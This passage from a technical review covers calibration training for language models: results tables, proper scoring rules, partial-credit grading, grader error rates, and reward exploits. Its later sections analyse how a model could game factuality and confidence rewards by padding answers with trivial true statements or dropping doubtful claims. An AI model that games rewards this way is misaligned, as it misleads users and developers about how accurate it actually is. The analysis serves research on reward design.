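| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.601 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

The ECE after factuality training equals the error rate, because those paragraphs contain no expressions of doubt and their readers end up certain. The model trained only on summaries is a fairer baseline, and training with the reader's reward improved on it in every row. Results with human readers closely match those with simulated ones. On BioASQ and biographies, the confidences were still far from calibrated.

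The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Phrases such as "I believe" are harder to score. For the biographies, Claude 2 converted such phrases into probabilities using a list from an earlier study of how people understand them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead represents the confidence that a phrase conveys as a spread of probabilities. It adjusts the wording after the model has answered, without training the model, so its calibration can be only as good as the confidence estimate it starts from.

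Zhang and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because confidence expressed in words is hard to evaluate automatically. There is therefore no direct test of whether scoring sentences or scoring readers works better.

### Answers that are partly right

A third option is to give the whole text, or each sentence, a grade y between 0 and 1. Ada Lovelace's biography might get 0.8. Let m be the average grade over texts that look the same to the model. The expected squared error of a report q is then

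(q − m)² + Var(y)

where Var(y) is the variance of the grade, so the best report is m. The log reward is linear in the grade and has the same best report.

When every grade is 0 or 1, the expected grade m is the probability that the sentence is right. When partial marks are allowed, m is only an average. A sentence that always gets half marks and a sentence that is entirely right half the time should both get a report of 50%, although a user who needs the sentence to be entirely right should never act on the first. Zhang and colleagues told the model in its prompt that its figure meant how certain it was that a sentence was correct, but their reward trained it to predict a rating, in which 4 to 6 meant a mix of accurate and inaccurate information. A developer who wants a probability could count only sentences with full marks as right, but then a small slip in a date would count the same as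 an invented event.

Partial credit also breaks RLCR's guarantee that the answer with the highest average grade earns the highest expected reward. For a grade y and a reported confidence q, the reward is y − (q − y)². If the model reports the average grade m, its expected reward is m − Var(y). A vague answer that always gets half marks earns 0.5. A specific answer with a 60% chance of full marks and a 40% chance of none earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, despite its higher average grade. Training would therefore favour the vague answer. Tan and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. With the Brier term alone, any predictable grade earns the maximum reward, so an answer that always gets half marks earns as much as one that always gets full marks.

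### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The chance that the grader marks it right is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645

A proper score makes 64.5% the best report. In general, if the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, an answer with correctness probability p has a best report of

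r = a + (1 − a − b)p

The reports run from a to 1 − b instead of 0 to 1, so in the example even an answer that is certain to be right should get only 90%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of graders used in reinforcement learning, gives error rates that make the distortion much larger. On MATH-500, a language model used as a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In tests where the wrong answers were artificially corrupted ones, the specialised grader AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of them but rejected 39.2% of right answers. The table shows the best reports under each grader.

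| Chance of being right | Example grader | Language model on MATH-500 | AceMath-7B-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 39% | 8% |
| 50% | 48% | 59% | 31% |
| 70% | 65% | 69% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% | 58% |

At 70%, the model's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so a developer who looked only at average confidence could miss the problem. But it would also teach a model to report 39% confidence in answers that are right 10% of the time.

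A developer who knows both error rates can recover the correctness probability as p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b). In the example, (0.645 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.7. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of answer. If the grader tends to reject one kind, such as answers with unusual wording, training with a proper score will lead the model to report low confidence in those answers even when they are right.

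Graders seem to have such tendencies. Exact string matching rejects valid answers in unexpected forms, as it did in Damani and colleagues' tests. Language models used as judges more often accept wrong answers than reject right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers accepted as right. The right answers they rejected on competition mathematics often used uncommon notation or methods.

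A judge's lack of knowledge explains only some of its errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined right answers that two trained models gave but a strict judge rejected. The judge could answer 81% of those questions correctly for one model and 67% for the other, compared with 96% and 93% of the questions where it had accepted the model's right answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and has a language model review the answers that the checker rejects. The rejections that the model overturns provide an estimate of how often the checker rejects right answers, which can be used to correct the training updates.

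Most long texts can't be graded by exact matching, because a biography, for example, has no single correct wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked GPT-4o's ratings of 312 sentences against two people's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the people's average, close to the 0.91 between the two people. When Llama-3-8B replaced GPT-4o for labelling the DPO training data, the trained model's ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.098. Part of that difference may arise because GPT-4o also graded the tests, and a model trained on its ratings also learns its rating tendencies.

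### Safe claims and missing claims

A model that chooses which claims to make can improve its scores without becoming more accurate about anything difficult. Suppose it gives 80% to each of the five claims about Lovelace, four of which are true, for an average Brier score of 0.16. If it adds fifteen statements such as "Ada Lovelace was a person" at 100% confidence, the average falls to 0.04 and the share of true claims rises from 80% to 95%. If it instead leaves out the false claim about her death, the share of true claims rises to 100%.

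Adding up the scores instead of averaging them doesn't solve this. Under RLCR's reward, a claim with probability p of being true earns p² on average if the model reports p as its confidence. Take four claims at 90% and one at 60%. Dropping the doubtful claim raises the average reward from 0.72 to 0.81, so averaging favours short, safe texts. Dropping it lowers the total from 3.6 to 3.24, so summing removes the incentive to leave it out, but the model then gains another point for every trivial statement it adds.

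Zhang and colleagues' reward has the same weakness. In the code printed in their paper, a sentence with a 70% chance of being entirely right and a 30% chance of being entirely wrong earns about 28.6 on average when its confidence is reported honestly. A sentence that is certain to be false earns 31.6 with a confidence of 0, and one that is certain to be true earns 33.1 with a confidence of 10. Those two rewards differ only because of a small bonus for accuracy. A model would therefore maximize its reward by writing only obvious truths.

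The trained models don't seem to have adopted this strategy. With GRPO, the average length went from 134 words to 131 and the average accuracy grade from 0.72 to 0.73. Adding many obvious truths would have raised the grade, and adding many deliberate errors would have lowered it. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 responses per method and found no repetition loops or fixed templates. A penalty for moving away from the starting model may have helped prevent the strategy, and a model trained for longer could still learn it. The DPO version gives the model less incentive to change the text, because both responses in each pair contain the same sentences.

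Experiments that reward factual accuracy without asking for confidence show the exploit more clearly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) first rewarded only the share of claims that were true. This share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model included more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Rewarding accuracy and relevance together raised the rate to 54.4%, with accuracy up 23.1 points and 23% more supported claims. Weighting detail heavily produced 88% more true claims than the original model but lowered the preference rate to 45.7%.

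These gains may depend on the training budget. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran one such method, FactGRPO, on a reduced budget. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on another set of questions, roughly a tenth of the published improvement, and the responses became less detailed.

Models also learn to avoid errors by giving brief or uninformative answers, as they did in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In that study, rewarding them for making as many claims as the original model restored the number of claims but produced the lowest accuracy of the methods tested on three benchmarks.

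Another remedy changes which claims count. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect accuracy score by repeating "Biden is a human", and proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards claims for being true and for covering a checklist of facts. The checklist comes from what the original model could state correctly, so the reward doesn't push the model to invent facts. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) takes a weighted harmonic mean of the share of claims that are necessary and correct and the coverage of points a good answer should include. This mean is low whenever either part is low.

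A coverage reward also sets a threshold for including doubtful claims. Suppose a good biography should contain five facts, the model is certain of four, and the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, weighted equally. Leaving out the fifth fact gives 100% accuracy and 80% coverage, for a score of 0.89. Including it gives a score of 1 if the model gets it right and 0.8 if not, so including it raises the expected score if the model has more than about a 44% chance of being right. A model trained this way leaves out claims below that threshold, so the reader wouldn't see a guess with a 40% chance of being right.

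Stating a confidence beside each claim lets the model keep such guesses, but higher accuracy can still come from making safer claims. Band and colleagues were surprised that their model trained only on summaries wrote more accurate biographies than the one trained for factuality. They attribute this to its higher proportion of less precise claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, for example, the model trained with the reader's reward expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland but used "certain" for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.
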